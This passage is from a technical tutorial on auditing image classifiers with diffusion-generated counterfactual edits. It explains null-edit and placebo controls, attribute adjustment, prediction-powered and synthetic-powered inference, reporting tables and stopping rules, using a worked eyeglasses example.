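Suppose the mean outputs after the placebo edit are 0.61 and 0.36, each 0.01 lower than after a null edit. This suggests that drawing something new adds little to the gap. If the extra gap of −0.01 is the same for added and removed eyeglasses, it cancels and the effect remains 0.30. This assumes that the placebo introduces the same flaws as the real edit and changes nothing else that affects the classifier's output. Xu's results for blurred photographs showed that a badly matched placebo can be misleading.

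*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses two such controls with models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed one object from each image and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. For the first control, they told the same editor to preserve the image, and this null edit changed the probabilities less than removing an object did. For the second, a language model sorted the removed objects by relevance to the question. Removing an irrelevant object is a good placebo because the editor does the same kind of work as when it removes a relevant one.

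Their measure counts changes in either direction as positive, so random changes add up instead of cancelling. It can show that removing an object matters more than regeneration does, but an auditor who wants to correct a mean needs signed changes.

### Adjusting for other attributes that changed

Neither null edits nor placebos reveal every unintended change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits that change hair colour, gender and make-up at once, because the classifier guiding them relies on correlated attributes. Unintended changes can also depend on the wording of a prompt. In *Causal-Adapter*, an edit that used the word "old" to make a man look older also added glasses with one description of the original image but not with another.

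When an attribute occupies a small area of the image, the auditor can check where the pixels changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region an edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and little outside. This check would work for eyeglasses but not for a patient's sex, which affects much of an X-ray.

Attribute predictors can find changes that have no fixed location. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* uses one to check whether edits related to an eye disease also changed the patient's predicted sex. The predictor was unreliable (F1 score 0.71), so the researchers counted only cases where it gave the same answer for both real images. Four clinically trained readers also judged whether two images showed the same eye. Each reader's 240 pairs included 60 pairs of real images, which give the readers' error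 rate on unedited images.

Suppose a predictor finds grey hair in 30% of the images generated with eyeglasses and 20% of those generated without. If a separate test shows that grey hair raises the classifier's output by 0.20, it contributes

(0.30 − 0.20) × 0.20 = 0.02

and the effect of eyeglasses falls from 0.30 to 0.28. The predictor's own errors make this correction too small. If it is right about 90% of people with grey hair and 90% of people without, the true difference in grey hair is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, and the correction should be 0.025.

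This adjustment assumes that the auditor has found every attribute that changed, and that grey hair has the same effect with and without eyeglasses. If she wants to measure the total effect of the edited attribute, she should not adjust for other attributes that it causes.

A faint pattern can also fool the predictor and the audited classifier at the same time. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* warns that six of its quality measures cannot detect such a pattern when it affects all the networks involved. The paper therefore also measures whether training on the edited images makes a classifier more accurate, since a meaningless pattern would not improve accuracy.

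### A generator from another family

Repeating the audit with a different kind of generator tests whether the result depends on the first one's flaws. Suppose a second editor gives mean outputs of 0.62 with eyeglasses and 0.30 without, and its null edits have gaps of +0.01 and −0.02. The uncorrected effect is 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the first editor. Subtracting each gap from its mean gives 0.61 and 0.32, so the corrected effect is 0.29, close to the first editor's 0.28.

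This agreement is useful because the two editors had different gaps. But if both were trained on similar photographs, they may share an error, such as omitting faint reflections in the lenses. Disagreement is more conclusive, because if the corrected effects were 0.28 and 0.10, at least one would have to be off by at least 0.09.

### A few real measurements and many generated ones

To correct errors that all generators share, the auditor needs real measurements of the effect. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few of these with many cheap predictions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the estimate for a mean as

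average prediction on the large sample + average of (real value − prediction) on the small sample

The second term estimates the bias of the predictions. The result is valid even if the predictions are poor, although it may be less precise. When the real sample is much smaller than the other sample, the method gains precision only if the prediction errors vary less than the real values do.

Eyeglasses suit this method because people can take them off. Suppose the auditor photographs 100 randomly chosen people with and without eyeglasses. On these real pairs, eyeglasses raise the output by 0.30. When the editor generates both versions of the same people, eyeglasses raise it by 0.26. The average error is 0.30 − 0.26 = +0.04, and adding it to the 0.25 from the 2,000 generated pairs gives 0.29.

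If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval is about 0.27 to 0.31. With only the 100 real pairs, and a standard deviation of 0.17 for their differences, it would be about 0.27 to 0.33. The auditor can also use the real pairs to test the assumption behind the null-edit correction, by comparing a face with generated eyeglasses to the same face with real ones.

Song, Kluger and colleagues list three conditions for the original method:

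- **The small sample represents the same population as the large one.** Here, the 100 people must resemble those in the 2,000 photographs, and the photographs must be of the same kind.
- **The prediction model learned from other data.** If the editor trained on the audit photographs, its errors on them will look too small and the interval will be too narrow.
- **The inputs are complete for everyone**, so that the model can make a prediction for each case.

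### Why ordinary photographs cannot supply the missing half

The null-edit correction resembles prediction-powered inference, since it also adds an average error from real images to a generated mean. But it violates the first condition, because the auditor measures the gap for eyeglasses only on people who already wear them and then applies it to people who do not. Song, Kluger and colleagues found that when the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself, every method they tested was biased, including analysis of the real data alone. The problem is worse in the audit because no photograph in an ordinary collection shows the same person at the same moment with the attribute changed.

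Real photographs can provide the mean output for each group as it is, and a baseline for null edits. The outputs for the other half of the images under each intervention remain unknown. People who wear eyeglasses average 0.70 with them on, but the mean for everyone else if they wore eyeglasses could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall mean with eyeglasses lies between 0.35 and 0.85. The same calculation without eyeglasses gives 0.20 to 0.70. Without further assumptions, the effect could therefore be anywhere from −0.35 to +0.65.

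Researchers can get real counterfactual images by physically adding or removing eyeglasses or a hat, or by repeating an X-ray on a different scanner, but they can't do this for sex or age. For sex and age, the estimate depends on assumptions about the generator or about which differences between people matter.

### Synthetic images with a guardrail

Two later methods limit how much harm bad synthetic data can do. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) reviews this work together with prediction-powered inference as ways to cope with scarce data.

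*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) builds on conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction uses labelled real images to set the threshold for including a label. With fewer than 19 of them, it can guarantee 95% only by listing every label, which is useless.

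The researchers tested 30 ImageNet classes, with 15 real photographs and 1,000 Stable Diffusion images for each. Using only real photographs gave prediction sets that contained every label. Using only generated images gave smaller sets, but for some classes these contained the right label less often than the target rate. The combined method matches each real score to a nearby generated one, within limits set by the real score's rank among the real scores. It gave informative sets that contained the right label at rates within the proven bounds, even for Siberian huskies, whose generated images differed considerably from real ones.

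Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, extend the idea to other problems, including tests of whether an effect exists. An auditor could run such a test three times:

1. On the real data, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm.
2. On the real and generated data together, again allowing 5%.
3. On the real data again, allowing 7%.

She reports an effect if the first test finds one, or if both of the others do. The chance of a false alarm cannot exceed 7%, however bad the generated data are, because those data can change only a borderline result.

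An ImageNet experiment with FLUX images shows why this protection matters. The generated Siberian huskies looked good, but when the researchers used only those images to set the threshold, the prediction sets contained the right label 60% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The network's scores on generated huskies must therefore have differed substantially from its scores on real ones. The researchers suggest first comparing performance on real and synthetic data, and leaving out the synthetic data if the difference is significant.

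Neither method removes the need for real counterfactuals. The first produces sets of labels, not average effects, and the second could test the effect of eyeglasses only if the auditor had real pairs like those of the 100 people.

### Learning the gap from earlier tasks

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) corrects a synthetic estimate without real data for the quantity of interest. The method uses earlier tasks with both real and synthetic results. It subtracts each task's synthetic result from its real one, then adds the average difference to the new synthetic result. The spread of the differences determines the interval.

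Suppose the auditor already has real and generated effects for 39 other attributes, with differences ranging from −0.04 to +0.09 and averaging +0.04. The corrected effect of the new attribute would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. In the simplest version of the method, which leaves out sampling error in the population values, the 95% interval runs from 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 to 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. With fewer than 39 earlier attributes, the method cannot produce a finite 95% interval.

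Tan and Zrnic tested the method on surveys and comparisons of language models, not images. In one test, GPT-3.5 simulated Americans rating social and political groups from 0 to 100. The researchers used 33 average ratings from 2016 to learn its errors, then estimated the corresponding ratings for 2020. Their corrected intervals contained the real average in 97% of cases, above the target of 85%. Intervals computed as if the simulated answers were real contained it in only 3%. The corrected intervals were not very precise, with a median width of 29.8 points.

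The guarantee requires the new task to resemble a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. An image audit may systematically violate this condition, because the auditor can measure the real effect of attributes that are easy to change, such as eyeglasses or a marker on an X-ray, but most needs a generator for attributes that are hard to change. She may learn little about a generator's errors in changing a patient's sex from its errors in drawing hats. Tan and Zrnic prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the tasks become less alike, but she would have to judge how different they are.

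### What to report

The report should define the effect precisely, including the population and whether it counts changes that the attribute causes in other attributes. It should give the uncorrected result and every correction separately, so that readers can reject one without losing the rest. For the worked audit, that part could look like this:

| Evidence | Effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
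| Generated images only | 0.25 | Equal gaps with and without eyeglasses |
| Gaps from null edits subtracted | 0.30 | Edited images have the same gaps as null edits |
| Adjusted for grey hair | 0.28 | No other attribute changed |
| Second editor, gaps subtracted | 0.29 | The editors do not share an error |
| Corrected with 100 real pairs | 0.29 | The 100 people represent the population |

It should also state the range from the sensitivity analysis, the number of real photographs used to estimate each gap, and the share of edits that passed inspection in each group. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, 2,841 of 8,000 candidates in one dataset and 2,466 of 6,000 in the other passed the filters, so the results come from a selected minority of images.

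Readers also need to know whether the classifier's output was used to select the images. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) kept only pairs in which removing a visual cue lowered the classifier's score by at least a set amount. That suits its study of how a cue's influence spreads through a network, but the average effect in those pairs would overstate the average across all images.

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) is a good example of documentation. The researchers chose every decision rule before the run that tested it, and published each image's role in training the generator, training the classifier and running the audit. In a later run, they rebuilt the classifier data and reproduced all 12,480 earlier TCAV runs exactly. This shows the calculation is repeatable, but repeating it would also carry over any error in the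 generated images.

### When to stop

The auditor should decide in advance which results would make her stop and report no effect size:

- Many edits do not show the requested attribute, or the pass rate differs so much between groups that some have almost no usable images.
- Placebo edits change the output about as much as the real edit does.
- The audit finds an effect for an attribute that the classifier cannot be using, or misses one that it is known to use.
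- Two generators still give effects with opposite signs after correction.
- The gaps differ by as much as the effect itself. For example, if the generated effect is 0.04 and the correction is −0.05, even the sign depends on the assumption about edited images.

If only the sensitivity range includes zero, she can report the range and say that the direction is unknown. A range that includes zero would not show that the classifier ignores the attribute.

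After a failed check, a researcher can improve the editor and start again with new photographs. But if she tries five editors and reports only the one that passed, she has selected a favourable result, so the report should include the four that failed.
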